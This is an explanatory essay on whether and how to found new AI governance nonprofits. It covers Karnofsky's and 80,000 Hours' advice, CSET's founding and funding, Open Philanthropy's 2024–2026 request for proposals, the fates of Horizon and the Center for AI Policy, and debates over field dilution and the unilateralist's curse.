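# Founding New AI Governance Organizations: The Career Advice and Its Risks

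## 2021: Holden Karnofsky's advice on who should start an organization

AI governance means the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of shaping them. Government officials and company staff do much of that work. AI governance organizations, usually nonprofits, do a good part of the rest through policy research, advocacy, training or standards work. The field is young enough that a newcomer can reasonably ask whether to join one of these organizations or start another. The advice on that question has changed a lot since 2021. Early advice reserved founding for people who could hardly imagine doing anything else, but by 2026 a large funder was publicly searching for founders.

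### What these organizations do and who pays for it

Research groups in the field work much like other Washington think tanks. In 2025 analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined nearly 3,000 AI-related Chinese defense contract awards to learn how commercial firms work with the Chinese military. Their colleagues testified before both houses of Congress that year, according to CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Advocacy groups press for or against particular measures, though researchers do some of this too. Three CSET analysts, for example, wrote a newspaper column against a proposed federal ban on state AI regulation. Training programs prepare people for policy jobs or give them a policy project to work on. The fellows in the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) are working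 on how the government evaluates advanced models before using them. Standards work turns a principle, such as that developers should test a model before release, into a procedure that a company can follow and an outsider can check.

Little of this work earns revenue, so most of the money comes from foundations and wealthy individuals. Some grants pay for one project. The Hewlett Foundation, for example, committed $5 million over five years to a single program on AI and cybersecurity, according to CSET's announcement of the grant's renewal. Other grants are general support, which an organization may spend as it sees fit. When CSET announced new funding in August 2021, Dewey Murdick, then its director, said this kind of support let researchers pursue the topics they thought most important without being tied to short-term deliverables.

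A founder usually has to set up the payroll, benefits plan and policies that an employee of an established organization would find already in place. *Should you start a nonprofit or join one?* describes founding as "relentlessly generalist" work, because founders also have to do the jobs they dislike or do badly. Money helps because it buys skilled staff, but the founder still has to find and manage them. A good fiscal sponsor, an existing nonprofit that lends a new project its legal status and back office, also helps. As a caution, the guide cites the head of a research organization who often tells a friend that he would like to just be a researcher.

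### Karnofsky's two aptitudes

In June 2021, Holden Karnofsky published an essay of career advice for longtermists, people who regard improving the long-run future as a key moral priority. He had himself co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and then became a leading figure at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. AI risk was one of several causes he had in mind, and almost nothing in his advice on founding organizations is specific to AI governance.

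Karnofsky built the essay around "aptitudes", skill sets that a person can develop in many jobs and later apply to many causes. He explained his reasons more fully on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. Most people, he said, guess wrong about where they will be in ten years. They can find out much sooner whether they are good at their current work, because colleagues will tell them and they will or won't be promoted. He also believed that the gap between an outstanding and a mediocre performer within one aptitude was mostly larger than the gap between one aptitude and another. These were impressions from experience, and when the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why progress on an aptitude should be easier to judge than progress along a career path, Karnofsky conceded that he was not really sure why he thought so.

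Under the heading "organization building, running, and boosting", Karnofsky's essay covers generally useful skills that help an organization meet its goals, often one that somebody else started years ago. Readers looking for advice on founding can easily mistake this passage for it. The skills include project management, people management, recruiting, fundraising, finance, office management, corporate law, and executive leadership. His examples included Open Philanthropy's own director of operations. 80,000 Hours' *Organisation building* likewise describes organization building as something an employee does to let an existing organization work at greater scale.

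Karnofsky wrote that people can develop these skills by taking a job at almost any organization that needs them. He especially liked small, fast-growing organizations, where a new hire can try many tasks and gain management experience early. He considered raises, promotions and good reviews signs of being on track. An even better sign was having close colleagues who were impressive themselves and would give a glowing reference. He thought that, early in a career, performing well mattered more than believing in the employer's mission.

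Karnofsky put founding under a separate heading, the "entrepreneur" aptitude, which he defined narrowly. He meant someone who invests in hiring, management, culture and vision so that the organization can keep working well after they leave, not someone who sets up an organization mainly to gain independence for their own research. He acknowledged that this person may not be the legal founder, since a later chief executive sometimes does most of the building. The two aptitudes therefore overlap at the top of an organization. They differ widely at the start of a career, when someone pursuing the first applies for a job and someone pursuing the second needs an idea for an organization.

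### The test of conviction

Karnofsky argued that a founder has more duties than anyone can learn to do properly. Founders have to do most of them just well enough, with little training or guidance, to save energy for the few that deserve real care. He thought the person best placed to choose those few is someone so convinced that the organization ought to exist, and can succeed, that they find it hard to imagine doing any other work. Such a person tends to know what the organization is for and will put up with long stretches of unsupervised work.

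Karnofsky advised everyone else to get a job first. A job teaches how organizations run and how some part of the world works, and it may eventually reveal a gap that the employee badly wants to fill. His threshold for founding varies a little within the essay. He asked for a "burning desire" to create the organization, then allowed that a strong vision might be enough. Later he encouraged anyone with an idea that could succeed, and that they would be extremely excited to pursue, to try it for the learning alone, even if the idea was an ordinary technology company. The advice as a whole is less strict than its most quotable sentence, but it does rule out deciding to be a founder and then looking for something to found.

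Karnofsky warned that a successful organization can take several years, and sometimes more than ten, to reach the point where its founder can responsibly leave. A founder who finds after eighteen months that the work does not suit them is less free to quit than an employee would be, because they have staff, donors and perhaps a half-finished program to consider.

Karnofsky suggested three signs that an organization is doing reasonably well in its first couple of years: sound finances, no clear disasters, and success in attracting talented people. After that, he wrote, whether it is doing well becomes a big judgment call. The three signs are easy to observe, but they are evidence of survival rather than impact. A policy group with one loyal donor and a good reputation among graduates could show all three without having improved any law.

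Karnofsky was also cautious because of the state of the field. In the interview he compared longtermism to a young organization that does not yet know what it is doing, and said this was the wrong stage to raise a lot of money and hire a lot of people. In his view, longtermists had no long list of concrete changes they were confident somebody should make. If he was right, would-be founders in 2021 had few well-defined things to build, so his caution reflected the timing as much as the founders themselves.

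Karnofsky closed the essay by discouraging people from following career advice, including his own, if it meant making a radically different choice because of what they imagined a particular person would think. He pointed out that an adviser can easily miss important things about someone's character or circumstances. He offered his points for readers to weigh on their merits.

### Does the advice hold back the wrong people?

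One reader returned to the essay's comments about six months after reading it to say that it had probably made their plans worse. The reader argued that emphasizing general skills comes at the expense of pursuing a goal directly. The essay had led them to think they should carry on much as before, with a little more attention to certain skills. In their view, someone exceptional who wants to change the world should work out what needs to happen and pursue it, which may mean making bets with a high chance of failure and a very large payoff, such as startups.

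The same reader then conceded much of the argument. Bold advice suits an audience of geniuses, the reader argued, but giving it to a broad audience would lead more people to fail, leaving the community full of people whose long shots didn't work out and who can't help much when it needs them. So the reader somewhat endorsed the safer, aptitude-based advice for a community as a whole, but asked that it not hinder those willing to take larger risks. The reader also admitted to not having reread the essay, and to suspecting that they were now investing too little in long-term skills.

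The objection weakens the aptitude framework more than the test for founders. Karnofsky already encourages people who are strongly committed to an idea, but his test may wrongly turn away potentially good founders who have no idea yet and might commit to one if somebody gave it to them. Another commenter raised this possibility, saying that Charity Entrepreneurship, a program that picks promising charity ideas and trains people to launch them, seemed to have produced more successes, and more consistent ones, than Karnofsky's advice would lead one to expect. The commenter suggested that perhaps the advice does not apply where a well-run program provides ideas, vetting and training to a strong pool of applicants, but did so tentatively and had not studied the results closely. The main disagreement is over whether founders need conviction before they start an organization or can develop it while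 building one.

### How 80,000 Hours amended the test

80,000 Hours also addressed that question in a career review of founding. According to the archive page, 80,000 Hours' *Founder of new projects*, the review first appeared in November 2021. Benjamin Todd wrote it, and Karnofsky had named him as a clean example of an entrepreneur for his part in building 80,000 Hours. Todd's *Founder of new projects tackling top problems* is a 2023 version. The current version, 80,000 Hours' *Founding new organisations*, agrees with Karnofsky on most points, but this should not count for much as independent support, because its three early signs of success and its passage on doing many things just well enough are nearly word for word Karnofsky's. Open Philanthropy was also 80,000 Hours' largest funder in 2021.

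Todd is more useful where he adds to Karnofsky's advice. He is warmer about founding, which he thinks may be the best route to social impact for people suited to it. He keeps the requirement of obsession, and explains that a person often has to work in an area for years before a gap in it really starts to bother them. People who decide to be entrepreneurs and then look for an idea tend to settle on one that sounds reasonable but isn't very good, and it seldom keeps them going for the five to ten years the work is likely to take. But Todd allows exceptions, because he has seen people start organizations out of a strong commitment to a problem, or to doing good in general, without any special passion for the program they ended up running. He thinks the common scepticism about taking someone else's idea is somewhat less justified for nonprofits than for companies, and suggests that people who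 can afford it take three to twelve months off to learn about ideas and test them.

A founder's conviction also doesn't show that the idea is good, and Todd offers checks that Karnofsky's essay lacks. For donors who try to maximize their impact, a new project has to look likely to meet their standard for cost-effectiveness. (Open Philanthropy later published its own terms for new organizations.) Founders overestimate their chances of meeting that standard for several reasons. Careful estimates usually come out lower than first guesses, and pilots do better than the full-scale programs that follow them. New staff might have done valuable work elsewhere, so hiring them can mean giving up much more than their salaries. A project can also get in the way of other people's work. Todd recommends starting with one small, simple version, perhaps alongside a job, and asking how little evidence would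 be enough to justify the next level of funding.

Two of his points are especially relevant to policy work. A nonprofit can't learn from its revenue that it is making the wrong thing, as a company can, so it has to rely on its leader's judgment. AI safety also requires specialist knowledge and connections, partly because a founder without them may accidentally set back the field. Todd thinks a person who makes meeting people the top priority can often acquire enough of both in about a year, though more is better. His evidence from business suggests a longer wait, since he cites a study of high-growth companies in which successful founders were typically middle-aged.

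### Jason Matheny and CSET

Karnofsky's one clear example from AI governance was Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, who already had extensive experience when he took that role. He had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research organization of the US intelligence community, and served as Assistant Director of National Intelligence. In 2018 he joined the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had just created. Before his government career he had worked at Oxford, Princeton and the World Bank, among other places, and co-founded two biotechnology companies, according to The Cipher Brief's *Jason Matheny*. He had also co-founded a nonprofit, New Harvest.

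He said in Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* that demand for policy analysis on AI had grown much faster than supply. He added that technologists and policymakers did not always consider the details of each other's fields.

Open Philanthropy provided $55 million over five years, beginning in January 2019. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the reasoning. Staff had spoken to leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking, and concluded that people in those fields respected Matheny and found him credible. They also thought he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. The grant was large by Open Philanthropy's standards at the time, in part because starting a new center takes a long commitment.

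Matheny's first colleagues were also experienced. Murdick, the director of data science, had been chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas had been a senior China analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, and Jamie Baker had sat for fifteen years on the federal appeals court for the armed forces. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had advised policymakers on AI while working at Open Philanthropy, so the funder and grantee knew each other well.

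Open Philanthropy acknowledged three ways the grant could go wrong. Nobody understood the risks of advanced AI well, so it might be too early to give useful advice. CSET might also do harm by drawing attention to the subject and bringing on regulation too early. Finally, the case for the grant depended heavily on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support if he left.

Matheny soon left, and by August 2021 Murdick was director. According to the Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, Matheny moved to posts in the White House. Open Philanthropy had added $8 million that January, and in August it recommended another $38.92 million in general support over three years. (CSET put the increase at $42 million; either figure brings the total above $100 million.) Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been "basically a risk"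 and that the new one was validation (*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*).

By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Former employees were working at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress. Toner replaced Murdick in September 2025, at first on an interim basis, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. CSET's *Helen Toner* now lists her as executive director. CSET (2026) reported that she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 about Chinese firms copying American AI models. The published list of donors for 2025, the year when funding from Open Philanthropy's earlier grants was due to run out, does not include Open Philanthropy. It does include Google's charitable arm, which gave at least $1 million, and Apple and the chipmaker NVIDIA,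 which gave much less. These are awkward donors for a body that advises on AI policy, although CSET says it takes money only from those who respect its independence.

Matheny succeeded by Karnofsky's definition, because CSET has carried on under two later directors. It is harder to tell whether CSET has improved American policy, since most of the evidence comes from CSET and its main funder and consists of reports, citations and jobs. The funder's decision to renew its support is some evidence, because it had a large sum at stake. But CSET is a poor guide to an ordinary founder's chances, since Karnofsky picked it as a clean example from among his own employer's grantees and gave no count of the organizations that had failed. The public record doesn't show whether Matheny could have imagined working on anything else, but it does show that he had about two decades of relevant jobs, earlier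 experience as a founder, a gap to fill that he could describe in a sentence, and $55 million. Few of the early-career readers Karnofsky was addressing had any of these, so for them the example mainly supports the other half of his advice, which was to take a job first.

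## 2024 to January 2026: How Open Philanthropy judged proposals for new organizations

Matheny could start CSET on a large scale because Open Philanthropy already knew his team and trusted him. On 17 July 2024, Hazell's *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* (2024) gave founders without such connections a public way to apply for funding. An RFP, or request for proposals, is a funder's public call for applications in a stated area. This one could fund a new organization, but its terms excluded most ideas for a new think tank.

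Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* covered work on catastrophic risks from AI, such as people deliberately misusing advanced systems or losing control of them. Work on lesser harms was out of scope. Anyone in any country could apply, in one or more of six subject areas:

- technical AI governance: the technical tools that rules depend on, such as model evaluations and security for AI developers
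- policy development: government policies worked out in enough detail for officials to debate and carry out
- frontier company policy: practices that leading AI developers could adopt by choice or under a legal requirement, such as incident reporting and outside audits
- international AI governance: routes to agreement and cooperation between states
- law: liability, antitrust and the drafting of sound legislation
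- strategic analysis and threat modeling: research on how fast AI may advance and how it could cause a catastrophe

### From a one-hour form to a grant

Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. Open Philanthropy suggested spending no more than an hour on it and aimed to reply within three weeks. Those who passed wrote a full proposal, which was expected to take two to six hours. They then waited up to three more weeks to learn whether staff would investigate. During the investigation, applicants could revise the plan with a staff member and settle the budget.

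A founder could therefore learn in about six weeks, with less than a day's work, whether the funder was seriously interested. But Open Philanthropy did not plan to give feedback on most expressions of interest, so a founder rejected at that stage usually couldn't tell whether the problem was the idea, their own experience or the timing.

Staff judged applications on six main criteria. A project needed a plausible theory of change, meaning the steps by which its work is supposed to lead to its goal. A track record could be success with similar projects or other evidence of promise. Strategic judgment meant making careful decisions under uncertainty, explaining the reasoning openly and considering how large an effect would be. On project risks, staff wanted applicants to identify the most important ones, because listing everything that might go wrong shows little judgment. Cost-effectiveness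 included the time a project would take from people outside it, such as evaluators and collaborators. The last criterion was scale, meaning the size of the grant.

Staff used the expression of interest mainly to assess the first three criteria. This put first-time founders at a disadvantage from the start, because staff considered their record before looking closely at the budget or the risks.

Open Philanthropy said it judged applications "holistically" and published no weights for the criteria. Some traditional foundations publish how many points each criterion is worth, so applicants can estimate their chances. One AI safety grantmaker has defended looser judgment by arguing that advocacy groups would inflate whatever funders counted, for example by booking hundreds of unimportant meetings. That is a real danger, but it doesn't explain why a funder couldn't tell a rejected applicant which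 criterion they had failed.

### What a new organization could ask for

Applicants could request money for a research project, a training or mentorship program, general support, or some other kind of project. Open Philanthropy gave general support mainly to organizations that had already succeeded in the same area, and expected them to plan similar work. It set a higher standard for these grants because broad requests are harder to assess. A new organization has no past successes, so in practice its founder had to propose a project.

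Open Philanthropy would consider creating a new organization to house a focused project with well-defined goals and activities. It discouraged new organizations with "broad or multifaceted objectives" and said those with several work streams would typically be out of scope. It reasoned that a new organization does better to start with a focused mission and become good at it before taking on more. By this standard, someone unknown to Open Philanthropy who proposed an organization like CSET through the RFP would have had little chance.

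The terms also varied with the type of work. For research, Open Philanthropy preferred a leader who had already produced good research and who would work at, or closely with, an established institution. It was open to newcomers with an especially promising and well-scoped project, and suggested that they name experienced advisers. These preferences gave many would-be think tank founders a reason to run their project inside an existing organization instead.

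Training programs were easier to start without a track record because they needed either a solid record or a compelling case that the program would reduce catastrophic risk. In August 2024, Open Philanthropy opened a second route, which Rose and Bergal described in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. The new program funded training, events, groups and media across AI safety, including governance, and was open to part-time projects and small grants to individuals. Rose and Bergal asked people whose ideas fitted both programs to apply through the governance RFP.

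### A sample budget

Open Philanthropy's first grant to an organization was usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Suppose a new organization pays four people $150,000 each and spends a quarter of the salary total on overheads such as rent, accounting and legal advice. It would need $750,000 a year, well within that range. A founder working alone on the same assumptions would need $187,500 a year, just below it. Open Philanthropy thought other funders should ideally support projects that small, but it would consider them if those funders had said no.

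Two years is also a short time in policy work. If hiring takes six months, and the founder has to seek a renewal six months before the money runs out, the full team has only one year of work to show. Few laws pass that quickly, so the founder would probably have to rely on earlier signs of progress, such as officials asking for the team's help.

The table applies the six criteria to two invented proposals, each from a first-time founder requesting this budget. One founder wants to write and test a standard form for AI developers to report safety incidents. The other wants to open an AI policy institute that publishes research, trains fellows, briefs Congress and hosts talks between governments.

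| Criterion | Incident-reporting project | AI policy institute |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | Developers try out the form, and regulators can then adopt one that works. | Each of the four activities needs its own explanation of how it reduces risk. |
| Track record | Experience with incident reports in aviation or cybersecurity would count. | Few founders have experience of all four activities. |
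| Strategic judgment | The founder can explain why this gap matters and which incidents to leave out. | The founder has put off choosing between the activities. |
| Project risks | Developers might adopt a weak form and use it to resist stronger rules. | A careless briefing could damage the reputation of the fellows and the talks as well. |
| Cost-effectiveness | Staff can weigh the cost against one result, including the time developers spend on it. | Staff have to divide the cost among four results that are hard to compare. |
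| Scale | Four people share one job. | Each activity gets about one person. |

The institute might do more good in the long run, and the reporting project could fail completely if no developer agreed to try the form. But staff could find out within two years whether developers were using the form, while an institute could stay busy for much longer without anyone knowing whether it was useful.

### Too many applications and too few donors

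On 16 October 2024, three months after the launch, Open Philanthropy announced that the number of applications had overwhelmed its staff. It kept the RFP open and still reviewed every submission, but raised the bar for moving to the next stage. It acknowledged that it would now reject some proposals it would previously have taken forward, so a rejection after that date was weaker evidence that an idea was bad.

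Funding was also limited. Open Philanthropy passed promising applications to Good Ventures, its main source of funds, and to more than 20 other donors. It estimated that these other donors would probably give more than $50 million to the area in 2024, although they turned down most of its recommendations. It also estimated that all philanthropy motivated by catastrophic risk from AI, including funding for technical research, was probably less than $200 million a year. Philanthropists gave about $10 billion to limit climate change in 2022, though Open Philanthropy was unsure how comparable the figures were.

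The shortage affected some kinds of organization more than others. Around the end of 2024, Open Philanthropy's AI governance staff publicly encouraged people to start or expand right-of-center policy groups and apply for funding. They said millions of dollars were available for this work and that they had found few strong opportunities despite years of looking. A founder with good conservative connections may have had better prospects than the RFP's general terms suggested.

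### Horizon and the Center for AI Policy

The Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) both started before the RFP. Horizon grew, while CAIP closed after two years.

Horizon's stated purpose is to help people gain experience of US government work on emerging technologies, and to help the government find experts. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists total assets of $20 million in 2024 and about $30 million in donations between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. In the RFP, Open Philanthropy listed Horizon's fellowship as an example of the training it could fund.

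Fellows work full time in places such as the Senate Commerce Committee, the Department of Energy and CSET. Horizon reported in a fellowship advertisement, reposted by the jobs site Rise, that more than 90% of its alumni had moved into full-time roles. It also reported in its review of 2025, as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, that its programs had helped more than 150 people into emerging technology policy over three years, a total that isn't limited to AI. This is good evidence that Horizon does the job it set itself, but some of these people would have found policy jobs anyway, and a count of jobs can't show whether they improved any policy.

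CAIP had the more ambitious goal of getting Congress to require outside audits of the most advanced AI systems and create an office that could block a system's release. According to its 2023 launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*, its first money came from private donors and a program called Lightspeed Grants. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, later wrote that four volunteers with no political experience launched CAIP. It hired its first professionals that winter and reached ten staff in January 2025.

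CAIP found fundraising easy at first. In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour call, and Green-Lowe found that recruiting an employee took about 80 hours, while raising a year's pay for that person took about one hour. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. By May it needed at least $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 in reserve, enough for roughly five weeks. Its budget was within the RFP's usual range, and at $160,000 per employee, it cost less per employee than the sample organization above.

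Green-Lowe appealed to the public for donations. He reported 406 meetings with congressional offices and 46 mentions in the mainstream media, and said that three offices had accepted suggested edits to their draft bills. None of those bills passed. CAIP's newsletter soon announced that the organization was closing for lack of funding, though Kraus still saw some chance that new donations would revive it (*AI Policy Weekly #77*).

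Both sides agree that the money ran out, but they give different reasons. Green-Lowe listed eight funders and individuals who had declined, including Open Philanthropy, and wrote that none had shared any specific criticism of CAIP's work. In its final email to CAIP, Open Philanthropy did give general reasons. It praised CAIP's thinking on policy but doubted its political skills and found its lobbying record too weak. It also applied an especially high bar because CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that can lobby more freely than a charity but whose donors get no tax deduction.

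A former employee, Tristan Williams, gave a third account in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025). He thought funders set the bar for advocacy too high, but people familiar with the funding persuaded him that CAIP's own mistakes had mattered more than he first believed. It had hired too quickly and put people in unsuitable roles. Staff disagreed about direction, and two members of the founding team left early. Williams noted that several other advocacy groups had launched with no public sign of funding problems, which makes a general refusal to fund advocacy an unlikely explanation. He wrote that "we don't really know" whether CAIP's work made a difference.

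Horizon's survival and CAIP's closure fit Open Philanthropy's advice to start with a focused mission, but they are weak evidence for it. Horizon had millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy's main partner, and job placements are much easier to measure than influence on Congress. CAIP's mission was also narrow in one sense, since it wanted one kind of law from one legislature, but its range of activities was broad. Green-Lowe argued that cutting activities would have defeated the purpose, because congressional offices had asked which part of the public CAIP represented and whom it had consulted, and CAIP lost credibility when nobody on staff had the job of finding out.

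If Williams was right, an advocacy group may need a lobbyist, a policy expert and an organizer almost from the start, and the advice to begin small suits a training program better. He also reported a reviewer's remark that newcomers need a reputation as experienced advocates to get funding but have few places to earn one.

### The RFP closes

Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, closed the RFP on 25 January 2026. The RFP's rules on new organizations had not changed since 2024. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* explains that staff would spend less time on this RFP and more on finding and filling gaps that might be critical. Coefficient Giving expected its total giving to AI governance to keep growing that year. It thought it would probably open more AI governance RFPs but had not decided when. In the meantime, founders with a well-defined project of their own had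 to find another way to approach it.

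## November 2025: The dispute over dilution, weak work and harm

Two months before the RFP closed, Ryan Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the AI safety field was still doing too little for founders. Kidd runs MATS, a program that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors. The piece drew long replies from people who run or work at other organizations in the field. Most of them were thinking of technical research, so some of their arguments apply only loosely to a think tank or an advocacy group.

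### Kidd's case for founders

Kidd mainly argues that a good founder multiplies other people's work by recruiting and training people who would otherwise do nothing on AI safety. One commenter added that a new employee's value is the difference between them and the next-best applicant, whereas an organization and all its jobs might not exist without its founder. As Todd had warned, this argument overstates the gain if the staff would have done useful work elsewhere.

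Kidd believed the field steers people away from founding because researchers get more status, higher pay and better access to advisers. He also thought that worry about AI catastrophe tends to attract cautious, theoretical people, who seldom start companies. He complained that 80,000 Hours' career review of founding "feels like a stub", and that Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals allowed new organizations but seemed to focus on individuals. He added that grantmakers had sometimes deliberately held back young organizations. He wanted funders to publish calls specifically for new organizations, with examples of projects they want people to start.

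He declared a conflict of interest, since he is a founder and builds up the field for a living. He described the post as "a lot of hot takes" with less support than he would have liked, and credited ChatGPT as coauthor.

At MATS, mentor applications were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and fellow applications by a factor of 1.8, but deployed research talent was growing by a factor of only 1.25. Kidd wanted the field to become ten to a hundred times larger in eight years. Growth by a factor of 1.25 a year would make it about six times larger. A tenfold increase would require a factor of 1.33 a year, which is fairly close to the existing trend, but a hundredfold increase would require 1.78, which is far above it.

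These numbers come from a research training program and don't measure growth in governance. *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page that summarizes other people's counts, puts growth in nontechnical AI safety staff at 30% a year, which would mean an eightfold increase in eight years. Neither growth rate shows that the field lacks founders. Applications can grow faster than placements because there are too few mentors, jobs or good applicants.

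Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, agreed that many more people should found organizations but called the post's arguments "quite weak". He replied that if Kidd simply wanted a larger field, people could join big employers such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb plenty of talent, though he thought the results would often be bad. That alternative is worse still for governance, where the big employers include the companies that new rules would bind. Habryka was most excited about founders who already had good strategic judgment and had shown it by publishing their thinking.

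### Dilution

Field dilution is a fall in a field's average quality, shared understanding or credibility as it grows. Kidd traced some of the funders' caution to an influential 2022 memo that opposed "mass movement building" in AI safety for this reason. He said he didn't really understand the concern, although he had described it clearly in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023). There he listed three criticisms of programs that expand the field too quickly: the programs produce more researchers than there are jobs, some of their trainees end up making AI more capable, and newcomers with naive or overly deferential views weaken the field's thinking. At the time he called these concerns "real and important".

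That same week, in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), Kidd argued that research organizations should stay small, because those that grow beyond what their managers can handle dilute their vision. This is a better argument for founding new organizations than anything in the 2025 post, because if existing organizations should stay small, a larger field needs new ones.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 people each write one report of quality 1, and 50 newcomers each write one of quality 0.5. Total output rises from 100 to 125, but average quality falls from 1 to 0.83. A policymaker who reads ten reports at random gets 8.3 units of value on average instead of 10, and would have to read twelve to be as well informed as before. A policymaker who can pick out the good reports loses nothing, and gains if a newcomer has covered a neglected subject.

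Kidd accepted that average quality might fall but expected the total benefit to rise. The arithmetic works as long as the newcomers don't put off stronger people. One commenter suspected they would, because the best people look for a field with a high density of talent. In the example, losing 25 of the original 100 people would cancel the gain.

Kidd's main reply was that later filters can maintain standards. Funders can reject weak applications, selective programs can turn people away, and forums can moderate posts. As a last resort, funders can slow the field's growth by giving less. He could cite his own program, whose acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025.

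Filtering has drawbacks, though. It takes up skilled people's time, as Open Philanthropy's overwhelmed staff had found in 2024, and a stricter filter overlooks more good candidates. It may also come too late, because beginners learn from their peers, and a crowded, weaker group of beginners can produce worse candidates for later selective programs. One commenter mentioned "Eternal September", an old internet phrase for newcomers arriving faster than a community can teach them its norms.

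Habryka was more worried about how applicants respond to filters. People who want grants and jobs learn what selectors look for and imitate it, which makes every signal of quality less reliable. He compared this to a market for "lemons", used cars with faults that only the seller knows about. A falling acceptance rate did not reassure him much, because many more people gaming the application would also lower it.

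The two men then disagreed about whether MATS's filter was working. Habryka thought the median participant had obviously become worse, and said half of the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd rejected that claim and cited better mentor ratings, placements and coding test scores. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had slipped slightly, though the earlier cohort had included more very weak people.

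Habryka and Kidd may both be right, since Habryka cared about strategic judgment and Kidd's measures mostly captured technical skill. But if well-informed insiders can't agree on whether a single program is improving, a busy legislator will struggle to rank the reports of a dozen institutes, especially since governance has no equivalent of a coding test.

Kidd also observed that the leading AI companies had grown two- to threefold a year without apparent concern about dilution. But as Todd had pointed out, nonprofits lack the feedback companies get from revenue, so the comparison offers little support for Kidd's argument.

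### Weak reports and slow feedback

A poor report can waste money even if it doesn't damage the field. The evidence on how much governments use think tank research is thin, and little of it concerns AI. Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, which draws on a study of government policy professionals, reports that many of them appear to believe most think tank research lacks credibility. Readers like these start by discounting anything from a think tank, so bad work by older institutes makes it harder for a good new one to be believed.

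Leeson, Ryan and Williamson (2012), in *Think Tanks*, compared spending by free-market think tanks in US states from 1997 to 2009 with eight policies the groups wanted to change, covering taxes, public spending and privatization. They found little evidence that the think tanks were associated with more pro-market policies, but stronger evidence of an association with more pro-market attitudes among citizens. They suggested that any influence on policy may take a long time. A study of this kind could miss a real effect if donors spend most where policy is moving against them. Still, the findings give founders reason to doubt that they can show a change in the law before a two-year grant runs out.

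Influence may also be too strict a standard. On Think Tanks' *Not influential but useful* argues that decision-makers rarely have time to gather and analyze evidence, so a think tank that does this for them is useful even if it doesn't sway the decision. That is a fair defense of careful work, but weak organizations can use it too, because "useful" is much harder to disprove than "influential".

Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to Kidd that founders constantly have to judge what is best and often get no clear signal when they are wrong, so there is a good chance that their organization will be mediocre. He was excited about more good founders but didn't want to promote founding loudly to junior people.

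The problem is probably worse in policy work. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* contrasts AI safety with road safety, where campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and still measure their success by counting deaths. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe in the same way. The right policy also changes as the technology does. Leicht points out that a movement formed to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025.

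Without a clear measure of success, founders look for approval instead. One of Kidd's critics named funders, AI companies and prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area as the main sources of feedback for AI safety nonprofits. An organization could satisfy funders and AI companies and gain prestige without making anyone safer.

Paid projects are also hard to stop. Salaried staff have a reason to want their project to continue, and they often know more than anyone else about whether it works. This makes Kidd's last resort, slowing growth through funding, harder than it sounds. Funders can stop paying, as they did with CAIP, but its closure didn't settle whether its work was good.

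### The unilateralist's curse

An ineffective institute wastes at most the money funders put into it, but a campaign that turns legislators against a whole set of policies can do far more harm than wasting its budget. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why well-meaning groups may launch harmful projects too often. Suppose that several groups could each carry out a project alone, and that each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of its value to the common good. The project goes ahead if even one group is optimistic enough, so the highest estimate decides the outcome. The more groups there are, the further that estimate tends to be above the true value.

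If *N* groups each have an independent chance *p* of mistaking a harmful campaign for a good one, the chance that at least one launches it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For ten groups with a 10% chance each, that is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. An eleventh group raises it to 69%, so a single new organization adds only a little to a risk that is already high.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland, and many other people could have released them. They suggest that groups in this position share their reasoning, discount their own enthusiasm or defer to a collective decision. In their model, a group should act only if its estimate is at least about half a standard deviation above zero when two groups could act, or a full standard deviation when four could. Voting helps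 even more. If the ten groups above agreed to act only with a majority in favor, the chance of launching the harmful campaign would fall to about one in 7,000.

All of these figures assume that the groups make independent errors. AI governance groups often read the same analyses, hire from the same fellowships and apply to the same funder, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If ten groups always made identical mistakes, the chance of a launch would drop from 65% to 10%, but a vote would no longer reduce it. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* noticed the same weakness in majorities whose members all take their opinions from one guru, and advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally".

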